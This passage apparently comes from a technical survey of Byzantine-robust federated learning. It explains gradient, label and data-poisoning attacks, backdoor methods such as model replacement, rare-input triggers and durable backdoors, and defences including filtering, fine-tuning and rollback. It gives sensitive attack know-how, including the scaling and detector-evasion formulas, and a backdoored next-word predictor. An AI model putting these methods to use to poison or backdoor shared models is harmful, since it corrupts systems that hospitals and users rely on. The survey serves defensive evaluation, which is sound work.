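In the late-training example, the honest standard deviation is 0.19, and the attackers are 0.30 below the honest mean, or 1.6 standard deviations. Suppose the honest differences are independent from round to round and the true gradient changes slowly. Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ then cuts the noise variance to a nineteenth and the standard deviation to 0.043. Attackers who keep sending −0.25 are now 6.9 standard deviations below the mean and easy to spot. If they move closer to the mean to stay hidden, the bias they can cause shrinks by the same factor as the standard deviation. The median's error falls from 0.075 to about 0.017, so the step is in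 the right direction again.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum, combined with a suitably robust rule, removes the part of the error floor that comes from noise. In their tests with 25 clients, momentum generally improved every rule they tried, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost all cases. Under their theory, steps should be smaller and momentum heavier as the share of attackers grows, so settings tuned without attackers may be wrong when attackers are present.

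Momentum can't average away heterogeneity, because a hospital with unusual patients differs from the others in the same direction every round, as an attacker would. The defence also assumes that the same clients are malicious in every round. If attackers could take a new identity each round, the lower bound would apply to every method, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. Worker momentum therefore suits a federation of hospitals much better than a population of phones, where most clients take part once and have no earlier gradients to average.

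### One large change among a million parameters

Attackers can also concentrate their changes on one parameter. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that rules such as Krum can accept these updates, and that the change an attacker can make to the parameter grows with the size of the model.

Take a model with a million parameters in which honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.001 in each. The squared distance between two honest updates is on average

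$$2 \times 10^6 \times 0.001^2 = 2.$$

An attacker sends the honest mean with 1 added to a single parameter. The squared distance from this update to an honest one is $1 + 1 = 2$, the same as between two honest updates. The update therefore looks typical by distance, even though one parameter has moved by 1,000 standard deviations. In general, the attacker can hide a change of about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations in one parameter, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Repeated changes of this size can make training converge to a useless model.

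The *Bulyan* defense selects updates with Krum and then trims each parameter separately. A value 1,000 standard deviations from the mean can pass the first stage but not the second.

Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so a federation of 20 can tolerate four and a federation of ten only one. It also discards most of the data. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a version that selects $n-2f-2$ updates and then averages $n-4f-2$ values for each parameter. With 51 clients and 12 attackers, it selects 25 updates and keeps one value per parameter, so there is no averaging to reduce the noise. Selecting so few updates can also raise the attackers' share, from 24% of all updates to 48% of those selected if all 12 attackers pass the first stage. This is why Bulyan lost more accuracy than the trimmed mean when Baruch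 and colleagues shifted every parameter slightly.

### Attacks fitted to a rule, and attackers who don't coordinate

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can search for the most harmful update that the rule will accept. Fang and colleagues designed such attacks on Krum and the trimmed mean in 2020. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr extended the approach in 2021 and added two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, for an attacker who doesn't know the rule. Min-Max picks a harmful direction and moves the malicious update as far that way as it can while keeping it no further from any honest update than the largest distance between two honest updates. In the late-training example that largest distance is 0.60, and the furthest Min-Max can go is −0.25, which is the value the attackers sent.

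These attackers normally coordinate. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, tested malicious clients that never communicate and know only their own data and the shared models they receive. Each client computes its honest update $\phi$ and sends

$$\phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\|\phi\|},$$

which shortens the update by $\mu$, or reverses it if $\mu$ is larger than its length. The client chooses $\mu$ by looking at how much the shared model usually changes from one round to the next.

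The table shows how many points of accuracy a digit classifier lost under each attack when 20% of clients were malicious. The SignGuard defence filters updates partly by the signs of their entries. FLTrust compares updates with a gradient that the server computes on a small trusted dataset.

| Defence | A little is enough | Min-Max | Fang | XFED |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Median | 8.0 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 12.2 |
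| Trimmed mean | 6.9 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| MultiKrum | 7.7 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| SignGuard | 5.3 | 25.2 | | 81.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | | 7.4 |

No attack is the worst for every defence. Fang's attack did the most damage of any to the median and the trimmed mean, and it was designed for the trimmed mean. SignGuard looks like the best defence in the table if the evaluator runs only "a little is enough", but it fails badly under XFED. FLTrust withstood every attack here, but only operators with trusted data on the server can use it.

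Attackers also need less coordination than many defenders might hope. The attackers in XFED succeeded with only a shared goal, which copies of the same malware would also have.

### Attackers who control only the data

Bouaziz and colleagues also ran these attacks using only training images whose gradients resemble the malicious ones. The attacker knows the current model, the optimiser and the aggregation rule.

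The headline result, in which poisoning 1% of the points reduced accuracy to random level, comes from one combination of a small convolutional network, plain gradient descent, averaging, and images that imitate the "a little is enough" attack. Three of the four runs diverged. Images that imitated reversed or orthogonal gradients only slowed training slightly at 1%. Poisoning 5% of the points drastically reduced accuracy even with MultiKrum set to tolerate 10%.

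Switching the optimiser to Adam, which rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, prevented the collapse. Without poison, the network trained with Adam reached its best accuracy, 67.1%, after 4 epochs (passes over the data). With 20% of points imitating a reversed gradient, it reached 61.2% after 34 epochs, which is still a serious attack for an operator who pays by the hour. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, were also vulnerable, but only at higher shares of poison and to a much smaller degree. The attack also weakened when the poisoned images had to stay close to real ones.

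An attacker may need to change only the labels, not the images. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) study this attack on a two-class model, where each example pushes the parameters towards or away from its own features, depending on its label. The attacker works out which label would push against the honest step and assigns it. With access to less than 25% of the data in each epoch, this kept accuracy near random. For a fixed number of flips, access to more examples helped the attacker more than permission to flip a larger fraction of them.

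The setting heavily favoured the attacker, which could see all the data and the model and relabel its examples every epoch, while the server used plain averaging. The model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, so the result is better evidence that such an attack is possible than of how much risk a neural network faces.

### Damage that appears only on new data

*Generalisation error* is the gap between a model's loss on the honest clients' training data and its loss on new data, and Byzantine clients can widen it.

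Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, measured this through *uniform stability*: how much the model's loss on any input can change if someone replaces one honest training example. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do badly on new ones. They studied a rule that averages the $n-f$ gradients that agree best with each other, for losses with a single valley. Data poisoning adds a term proportional to

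$$\frac{f}{n-f}$$

to the instability. Byzantine clients, once they make up at least a third of the total, can add one at least proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}.$$

With 15 clients, six of them malicious, the two expressions are 0.67 and 1.41. The gap widens as the malicious share approaches half.

Byzantine clients do more harm because they can react to the honest clients' messages. In the proof, they switch to a different attack as soon as one example changes, so training on two nearly identical datasets moves in opposite directions. A data poisoner in this analysis must choose its dataset before training starts, but the attackers in the two data-poisoning experiments above recompute their poison as training proceeds, so the milder bound doesn't cover them.

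In a simulation with 15 clients, Byzantine attacks also caused larger generalisation errors than the worst data poisoning when fewer than a third of clients were malicious. Nobody has proved whether the gap in that range is a constant factor or grows with the number of clients. Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to show that a client computed its update from data it committed to in advance. This would limit a Byzantine client to poisoning its data, though the server would still need a robust aggregation rule.

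Clients sometimes add random noise to their updates so that the server can't infer individual training examples. A follow-up paper, *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars et al., 2026), proved that a little noise makes generalisation worse when Byzantine clients are present, because it interferes with the robust rule. With enough noise, the attackers can no longer tell whether a particular example is in the data, which is the signal they react to. Beyond that point, more noise improves generalisation, though it still makes the training data harder to fit. Evaluators should therefore test with the noise level that the system will actually use, because a test without noise could miss the worst case.

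### Running the tests

The tests should take place in a simulation, where the evaluator knows which clients are honest.

1. Train with plain averaging and no attackers. If this goes badly, the problem is the model, the data or the learning rate.
2. Train with the robust rule and no attackers. The difference is the price of the defence.
3. Add up to $f$ attackers and run gradient reversal, "a little is enough" with several values of $z$, inner-product manipulation with several multiples, Min-Max, and an attack fitted to the rule. Start some attacks at the beginning and others late in training.
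4. Repeat every test with several random seeds and retune the learning rate for each defence. Three diverging runs out of four could easily have been a single run that didn't diverge.

Researchers can easily skip the second test and then blame attackers for a fault in the rule. For example, the two medians neglect rare digits without any attacker present, and Karimireddy and colleagues saw this even when the clients had similar data.

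The most informative plot is the inner product of the server's combined gradient with the honest average, round by round. If the inner product is often negative, attackers are reversing steps, even if accuracy hasn't fallen yet. The evaluator should also plot the ratio of the rule's squared error to the honest variance, the loss on honest data and on new data, and accuracy for the worst class. The number of rounds needed to reach a target accuracy shows whether the attack slows training. The share of malicious updates that pass the filter is less useful, since Bouaziz and colleagues found that a high share didn't always mean a successful attack. Results should include final accuracy, because the best accuracy reached during training can hide a later collapse.

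In a live system, the operator doesn't know which clients are honest and has to experiment. If a smaller learning rate fixes the problem, the cause is more likely poor tuning than an attack, because shorter steps don't correct a biased direction. The operator can also run a few rounds several times from the same checkpoint, leaving out a different group of clients each time, and compare the results on trusted data. If training recovers only when one group is absent, that group is suspect, though it may consist of honest clients whose data conflict with everyone else's.

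### Rolling back after an attack

Removing the attackers may not repair the model. In one experiment by El Mhamdi and colleagues, an attack that lasted 50 epochs left the model stuck for the remaining 950. An operator who finds an attack should therefore exclude the suspects and run two short trials, one from the current model and one from a checkpoint saved before the suspects first took part. If the older checkpoint catches up or is clearly improving faster, it is the better place to restart. It may be unclear when a subtle attack began, which is a good reason to keep some very old checkpoints.

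Retraining from a checkpoint makes honest clients repeat their work, and some of them may have left. FedRecover, which Cao, Jia and colleagues proposed in 2022, reduces this repeated work. The server stores the model and each client's update from every round. Once the operator has identified the malicious clients, the server replays training without them, estimating most of the remaining clients' updates and only occasionally asking for exact ones.

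The method depends on finding the attackers first, which is hardest for the attacks in this section. It also requires storing the clients' updates, which takes 200 gigabytes for 1,000 rounds with 100 clients and 2-megabyte updates. Under ordinary secure aggregation, the server can't read individual updates or replay them, so the operator has to retrain from a checkpoint.

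## Why a converged model can still contain a backdoor

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants training to succeed. The attacks in the previous section are meant to keep the honest loss high, and a convergence guarantee limits their success. But a backdoor can leave the honest loss as low as it would be without the attack. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) wrote in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the early Byzantine-tolerant rules ensure "convergence (but not integrity)".

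The photo app shows the reason. Suppose the model scores how much a photo $x$ looks like a bird with

$$s(x) = s_w(x) + v\,t(x),$$

where $s_w(x)$ is an ordinary score that depends on the parameters $w$, and $t(x)$ is 1 if the photo has a small letter F in the corner and 0 otherwise. If no honest client has a marked photo, $t(x)$ is zero on every honest example, so

$$F_H(w,v) = F_H(w,0) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial F_H}{\partial v} = 0 \quad\text{for every } v.$$

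Changing $v$ from 0 to 1,000 turns a model that is unaffected by the mark into one that classifies every marked photo as a bird, but it doesn't change the honest loss or its gradient. If one of these models satisfies $\|\nabla F_H\|^2 \le \varepsilon$, the other does too, even with $\varepsilon = 0$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ with a better aggregation rule therefore doesn't rule out the backdoor.

Real networks have no parameter reserved for the letter F, and a few honest clients may hold marked photos. In that case, the honest loss depends only weakly on the backdoor. If one honest photo in 100,000 has the mark, and each marked photo contributes a gradient of length 10 while the model gets it wrong, together they add at most 0.0001 to the length of the honest gradient. The square of that amount, 0.00000001, is far below any realistic error floor.

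So the theorem permits a backdoor. Whether attackers can install one depends on the aggregation rule, how much honest updates vary, and how often the attackers take part.

### How a small bias can keep growing

In a hypothetical example, four of 20 clients are malicious, and the server uses the coordinate-wise median. The honest values for one parameter are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If all four attackers send values above every honest one, the server averages the tenth and eleventh smallest honest values instead of the eighth and ninth, which it would average without the attackers. This makes the median about $0.31\sigma$ too high.

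Let $v_t$ be the parameter's distance from its best honest value after $t$ rounds. With step size 0.1,

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - 0.1\,(h\,v_t - 0.31\sigma),$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the honest loss, or how strongly honest gradients pull the parameter back as it moves away.

| Curvature $h$ | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $0.20\sigma$ | $0.31\sigma$ | $0.31\sigma$ |
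| 0.01 | $0.31\sigma$ | $2.9\sigma$ | $20\sigma$ |
| 0 | $0.31\sigma$ | $3.1\sigma$ | $31\sigma$ |

With curvature 1, the error stops growing once the pull from the honest data equals the bias. With curvature 0, the honest data don't constrain the parameter, so the error grows by $0.031\sigma$ every round. The median's squared error stays at about 0.1 times the honest variance throughout, within the proven limit of 7.1 times for a federation of this size.

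The example assumes that the attackers take part in every round and always push in the same direction. It also assumes that honest values are independent and their spread stays constant. In the last row, the honest values average zero but still vary, perhaps because clients compute gradients on small batches or add noise for privacy. Without attackers, that variation would move the parameter by only about $1\sigma$ in 1,000 rounds.

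Several ordinary measures limit the drift:

- If the server clips each value to between $-0.1\sigma$ and $0.1\sigma$, the parameter can move at most $10\sigma$ in 1,000 rounds.
- Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly each round, acts like added curvature. At a strength of 0.1, the drift levels off at $3.1\sigma$.
- Stopping after 100 rounds also leaves $3.1\sigma$.
- If the step size falls as $0.1/t$, the drift after 1,000 rounds is about $0.23\sigma$.

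Each of these also slows or erases what the model learns from honest clients with rare data. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) suggests worker momentum as a remedy for this build-up. With $\beta = 0.9$, momentum would cut the $31\sigma$ to about $7\sigma$, provided the spread comes from noise that changes every round.

A backdoor usually needs changes to many parameters, which makes it easier for attackers to hide. *SpectralKrum* points out that the median and the trimmed mean ignore relationships between parameters, so a change can be small in each parameter but large overall. For example, a shift of $0.31\sigma$ in each of a million parameters has a Euclidean length of $310\sigma$.

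### The dispute over whether backdoors are practical

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced *model replacement*. The attacker trains a model $w^*$ that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor, then sends

$$\Delta = \gamma\,(w^* - w_t),$$

with $\gamma$ large enough to cancel the division in the server's average. This is Blanchard and colleagues' lemma with a working model as the target. It works best late in training, when honest updates nearly cancel out.

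"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested its model-replacement attack on two tasks. In the first, 100 clients trained an image classifier, ten of them in each round, and the attacker wanted it to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. In the second, about 83,000 Reddit users trained a next-word predictor, 100 per round, and the attacker wanted it to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". One malicious update in one round brought backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, with no effect on main-task accuracy. Ordinary data poisoning in a single round failed. An attacker could also backdoor ten sentences at once, each with at least 90% success, and lose less than one point of accuracy on the main task.

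To get past filters, the attacker can train on the combined loss

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ano}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ rewards correct answers on both normal and backdoor examples, and $L_{\text{ano}}$ penalises whatever the server's detector considers unusual.

The image experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. Only the attacker had photos with the backdoor feature, and the success rate was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of just three held-out photos.

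Sun and colleagues replied with a test in which honest clients did hold correctly labelled examples of the target. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s by certain writers as 1s. With 30 target writers (about 300 images), the attack weakened when attackers made up less than 1% of clients. Targeting more writers also made the attack harder.

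Most of the protection in Sun and colleagues' defence came from norm bounding, which limits the length of each update. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 largely stopped the backdoor. Assuming equal weights, that limit lets one of 30 clients move the model by at most 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 wasn't enough alone, but adding a little random noise to the model made it effective, with little loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues noted that an attacker might still find a more harmful update within the limit, or plan an attack over many rounds.

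In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded with backdoors triggered by rare inputs. They kept the digit task, the 3,383 clients and the 30 clients per round, but took their 7s from old Swedish church records, whose handwriting style did not appear in any honest client's data. In other tasks, the attacker made a classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, or a sentiment model label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

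The strongest attackers trained on a mixture of normal and rare examples, and repeatedly pulled their model back to within a fixed distance of the shared one, which kept the update under a norm bound. With one attacker every ten rounds and a well-chosen distance, the attack got past norm bounding, Krum, MultiKrum and the geometric median. Attackers who could change only their data did worse. They got past norm bounding and the geometric median, but Krum stopped them, and MultiKrum stopped them on images but not on tweets. Adding enough noise also stopped the backdoor, but it reduced ordinary accuracy, and accuracy on Southwest planes fell the most.

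The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because they tested different inputs. When Wang and colleagues gave half of the rare examples, correctly labelled, to about 2% of the honest clients, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. It weakened further when about 5% of honest clients held 90% of the examples. Sun and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence only about backdoors that contradict honest data.

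Rare triggers can also need smaller updates. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a length of 53.3. Replacing "is" with "tastes", a word about 800 times rarer in their data, reduced the length to 26.7. A norm bound therefore restricts common triggers more than rare ones.

### What the theorem about adversarial examples proves

Wang and colleagues also linked backdoors to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained model get them wrong. They proved that if small alterations to the rare inputs can make a network get them wrong, then under certain conditions a small change to the network's parameters will make it get the unaltered rare inputs wrong without changing its answers on the honest data.

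The proof changes one layer of the network. Let $W$ be that layer's weights and $a$ the list of numbers that the layer receives for a given input. For a rare input, let $a'$ be what the layer would receive if someone had altered the input to fool the network. The attacker looks for a change $C$ to the weights such that

$$C a = 0 \ \text{ for every honest input}, \qquad C a = W(a'-a) \ \text{ for every rare input}.$$

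The first condition leaves the layer's output on honest data exactly as it was. The second gives each rare input the output that its altered version would have produced, so the rest of the network makes the same mistake. If the lists $a$ for all the inputs are linearly independent, such a change exists, and the smallest one satisfies

$$\|C\| \le \frac{\epsilon\,\sqrt{m}}{\rho}.$$

$\epsilon$ limits the size of the alterations, $m$ is the number of rare inputs, and $\rho$ measures how far the lists are from being dependent. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $m = 100$ and $\rho = 2$, the length of the change is at most 0.5.

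This extends the letter-F argument to actual networks, since the new model has the same honest loss as the old one. But the independence condition requires the layer to receive at least as many numbers as there are honest and rare inputs combined, so a dataset of 50,000 images would need a layer that receives more than 50,000 numbers. Narrower layers may still allow an approximate version, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also shows only that a harmful change exists, not whether a few clients can push it through a given aggregation rule.

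A lower bound in the same theorem explains why attackers choose rare inputs. If the layer receives almost the same values for a backdoor input and an honest input, $C$ must be large to act very differently on the two.

### Natural-looking triggers under robust rules

Most tests of federated backdoors use artificial marks such as a coloured square in a corner. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested triggers that could occur in ordinary photos. Sunglasses caused a hair-colour classifier to classify hair as black, and a small blue cap above a stop sign caused a traffic-sign classifier to classify it as a different sign. They used an image-editing model to add the objects to real photos.

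The SABLE attack trains on pairs of photos that differ only in the trigger, which is sunglasses. It pushes the model's internal representations of the two photos apart, so that the model learns to react to the sunglasses and not to the face. It also penalises parameters for moving away from the shared model. The experiment used eight clients, two of them malicious, and all eight took part in every round.

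The table compares SABLE with a simpler attack that trains on clean and triggered photos without these additions. All figures are percentages. The accuracy without attackers is that of a model trained with only the six honest clients.

| Task and network | Rule | Accuracy without attackers | Accuracy under SABLE | SABLE's attack success | Simpler attack's success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Average | 86.0 | 84.5 | 81.3 | 77.2 |
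| | Trimmed mean | 85.5 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| | MultiKrum | 87.5 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 52.1 |
| Hair colour, VGG-16 | Average | 84.3 | 87.0 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| | Trimmed mean | 83.0 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| | MultiKrum | 81.6 | 80.9 | 94.5 | 79.1 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | Average | 96.8 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| | Trimmed mean | 96.1 | 96.6 | 99.4 | 97.8 |
| | MultiKrum | 96.3 | 92.5 | 98.4 | 63.4 |

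The trimmed mean gave little or no protection against either attack. MultiKrum reduced the simpler attack's success considerably, but not SABLE's. The traffic-sign model trained with the trimmed mean misread 99.4% of the marked stop signs, yet an operator who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to suspect it. Under MultiKrum, however, SABLE lowered accuracy by up to eight points, which an operator might have noticed by comparing the model with a trusted baseline.

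These conditions favoured the attackers. They made up a quarter of the federation and took part in every round, and Herath and colleagues measured success over the last ten rounds, while the attack continued. They also did not compare the hair-colour figures with those of a clean model, which would mislabel some people in sunglasses as black-haired. The traffic-sign result is harder to explain by such mistakes.

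### When a robust rule does stop a backdoor

Robust rules restrict backdoors. They block model replacement in its original form because they limit outliers such as an update scaled up a hundredfold. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke 13 defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, but their attackers knew every honest update in advance and kept their own changes small enough to pass.

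The drift example also fails completely if most clients send exactly zero for the parameter. When 11 of 20 values are zero, the median is zero whatever the other nine are. The trimmed mean is zero if all 16 honest clients send zero, since it removes the four attackers' values. In the letter-F model, honest clients never see the mark, so their gradient for $v$ is exactly zero. The attackers therefore couldn't move $v$ to install the backdoor under either rule, even though the backdoor would satisfy the convergence theorem.

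This protection is most likely where clients use separate parts of a model. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, 94% of the parameters were word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent individual words), and each client changed only the embeddings of words in its own data. A median would therefore stop a small group of attackers from changing a rare word's embedding, but it would also stop the few honest clients who use that word from teaching it to the model. Without any attack, the median reduced the predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

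In most other networks, clients share parameters, and even honest clients who never see the trigger send small non-zero values for them. This removes the exact majority and makes the drift possible. Noise that clients add for privacy has the same effect.

Krum and MultiKrum don't offer this protection, because they accept or reject whole updates. If a malicious update is close enough to the others overall, the server accepts its change to $v$ along with everything else. Krum can even help the attacker by adopting the backdoored model without averaging it with anything. This happens when the malicious update is closer to its neighbours than any other update is to its own, as in Baruch and colleagues' attack. In a test by Herath and colleagues with ten clients, SABLE was most effective against MultiKrum when few clients were malicious, while the trimmed mean resisted it better. When 40% of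 clients were malicious, the attack succeeded every time against both.

When Krum rejects a backdoored update, it may reject honest clients' updates for the same reason. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled photos of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of those clients' updates.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Attackers on phones can't count on taking part in every round, and honest training tends to erase a backdoor while they are away. In the drift example, once the attackers leave, honest updates shrink the error by a factor of $1-0.1h$ per round, where $h$ is the curvature. Halving the error takes about seven rounds when the curvature is 1 and about 700 when it is 0.01. The low-curvature parameters, which attackers can push furthest, are therefore also the slowest to recover.

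Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors inserted in the first rounds of training disappeared quickly, because honest clients' updates were still large, while those inserted near convergence tended to last. A backdoor triggered by striped walls lasted longer than one triggered by green cars. The researchers suspect that green cars look more like honest clients' photos, so those clients' updates overwrite the backdoor sooner.

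*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that makes a backdoor last longer by avoiding the parameters that changed most in the shared model's previous round. In a test on a next-word predictor, the server used norm bounding and averaged the clipped updates. An ordinary backdoor fell below 50% success 11 rounds after the attackers left, and a Neurotoxin backdoor did so after 67. Taking the median instead might work better against Neurotoxin than against an ordinary backdoor if honest clients leave some of the parameters Neurotoxin chooses completely unchanged.

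The difference between 11 and 67 rounds matters a great deal when the server samples clients at random. Suppose an attacker controls ten phones in a million and the server samples 1,000 per round. A malicious phone takes part about once every 100 rounds. If each appearance fully restores the backdoor, one that lasts 11 rounds works about 10% of the time, and one that lasts 67 rounds works about half the time. Those are roughly the chances that an operator who releases a single finished model releases one with a working backdoor.

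Newer attacks last much longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients left after 400 rounds, and their backdoor remained effective for more than 1,000 rounds, while a Neurotoxin backdoor gradually faded. With no defence in place, the attack in *SPA* (2025) ran for only 100 rounds and kept over 90% success for more than 900 rounds afterwards. Robust aggregation rules shorten these times, but backdoors can still last for many rounds. *DOPA* (2025) reports success near 100% for 2,000 rounds under the geometric median, and says the attack remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean.

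The fading of backdoors over time protects small federations less, because a malicious member can take part in every round until someone removes it. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) includes a test with 20 clients, four of which attacked for the first 300 rounds. Across the paper's scenarios with persistent attackers, its measure of backdoor survival was still above 50% in half the cases 600 rounds after the attack ended.

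A backdoor can also fade to a low level and stay there. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) had four simulated agencies train a detector for crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One agency taught it to treat incidents in poor light as normal. With occasional attacks and plain averaging, the detector missed 56.7% of such incidents at the peak, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Within about 20 rounds of the last attack, the miss rate dropped below 50% and stayed there, but it still exceeded 25% in an average of 336 later rounds. Some of those misses may be ordinary errors, because dark video is hard to classify even without a backdoor.

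## Defending against changes to specific outputs

A backdoor can remain in a model after training converges, so a defender who wants to protect specific outputs needs more than a robust aggregation rule. There are three main options.

| Approach | What the defender gets | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Limit or exclude unusual updates | Updates far from the honest ones have little or no effect | An honest majority and, for most methods, access to individual updates |
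| Remove the backdoor after aggregation | Weakly planted backdoors disappear | Trusted data on the server |
| Certify individual predictions | A stated number of malicious clients can't change a given answer | Lower accuracy, and often many models |

### Why filtering and fine-tuning stop different attacks

Fenaux and colleagues classify backdoor attacks by how far the malicious updates are from the honest ones. Let $T(w,d)$ be the update a client gets by training the current model $w$ on data $d$. Each client $i$ has data $d_i$, and the $m$ malicious clients among the $n$ add backdoor examples $b_i$ to theirs. The *deviation* is

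$$\delta = \Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} T(w,d_i)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1m\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} T(w,d_i\cup b_i)\Big]\Big\|_2,$$

the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one.

Filters such as Krum catch large deviations, because when most clients are honest, an update far from most of the others is probably malicious. But a filter has to tolerate the normal differences between honest clients' updates, so it will also accept a malicious update that is close enough to the honest ones. We write $\delta_1$ for the distance above which the filter stops every backdoor.

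Fine-tuning works best on small deviations. After aggregation, the server trains the model further on its own clean data and moves it towards the result $w_{\text{clean}}$:

$$w' = (1-\gamma)\,w+\gamma\,w_{\text{clean}}, \qquad 0\le\gamma\le 1.$$

Fine-tuning can overwrite a small malicious change in a few training steps, but a large change takes more steps, which also erase what the model learned from honest clients. We write $\delta_2$ for the distance below which fine-tuning removes every backdoor.

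Suppose a filter stops everything beyond a distance of $\delta_1=5$ and fine-tuning removes everything within $\delta_2=3$. An attacker who stays at a distance of 4 evades both. If fine-tuning worked up to a distance of 6, it would remove everything the filter let through. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no such gap, with $\delta_2\ge\delta_1$.

The paper's two main propositions are that filters do better as $\delta$ grows and that fine-tuning does better as $\delta$ shrinks. It supports them with short informal arguments, not proofs, and neither holds for every defence. In the letter-F model from the previous section, unmarked photos give a gradient of zero for the backdoor parameter $v$, so fine-tuning on them would never remove even a small backdoor. In the paper's tests, attackers beat one robust rule, median of means, by making their updates far larger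 than the honest ones.

### Tests with a fully informed attacker

Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update before sending anything. They designed attacks on 13 defences, including their own fine-tuning method, and ran seven of the attacks. They expect the other six defences to fail for similar reasons.

The attacks follow from the framework. To evade norm bounding, the attacker scales each update to exactly the maximum length allowed. To evade Krum, all malicious clients send the same update, and if Krum doesn't select it, they move it towards the average of the honest clients' updates until Krum does. To counter fine-tuning, the attacker enlarges the updates so that removing the backdoor would also damage the model.

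The table shows results for 20 clients training a ten-class photo classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model classifies as the attacker intended. A defence counts as broken if this rate passes 50%. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips the ones it keeps and adds noise. Multi-Metrics scores updates by three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%. Median of means averages updates in random groups and takes the median of the averages.

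| Filter or rule | Attackers needed to break it alone | Attackers needed with fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

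The last two columns give results for eight attackers in the first three rows, and for the number of attackers that broke the combination in the other two. Fine-tuning alone failed against one attacker.

The first three combinations also defended against eight attackers in two other tests. Attack success ranged from 12.6% to 37.9% when the photos were unevenly distributed among clients, and from 11.7% to 37.1% on handwritten digits.

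These are strong results against such a powerful attacker, but the 50% threshold is generous. Older attacks that didn't adapt to the defence mostly succeeded on 3% to 4% of images against the same combinations, so ordinary mistakes can't explain a rate of 35.5%. If the model controlled access to a building, an intruder with the trigger would get in about one time in three.

The combinations also reduced accuracy. With eight attackers and no defence, the photo classifier's accuracy was 84.6%, 5 to 10 points higher than with the three successful combinations. The filters caused some of that loss, since accuracy was about 80% with FLAME or Krum alone.

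The server also needs clean data, between 1% and 4% of the total. The main tests used 2,000 images, slightly fewer than an average client held, and using more helped little. The images could come from a trusted member, a public dataset or volunteers. Collecting such data is easier for a group of hospitals than for a keyboard app whose operator has promised not to collect messages. The fine-tuning method needed a limit on the size of its gradients, because the original version, designed for centralised training, often destroyed federated models.

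A better attack on the combinations may exist, because the team reused the attacks it had designed for each filter. It argued that the largest deviation a filter allows is also the hardest to remove by fine-tuning, but the size of the deviation isn't the only thing that affects removal. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review with 875 training runs of its own, compared a trigger that every attacker used whole with one split into pieces at the corners of the image. Aggregation defences filtered the two about equally well, but after Neural Cleanse, a repair method that searches for the trigger, the split backdoor kept 23 points more attack success.

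Operators without clean data could try to make backdoors harder to plant. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanDam*, argue that attackers exploit neurons that honest training rarely changes. Before each round, their server trains those neurons on public images unrelated to the task, so that honest updates will conflict with the backdoor. They proposed this because filters miss some malicious updates and the damage accumulates. One detector caught 80% of malicious updates in the first 100 rounds, but the backdoor still grew, and as it grew, the detector became less effective.

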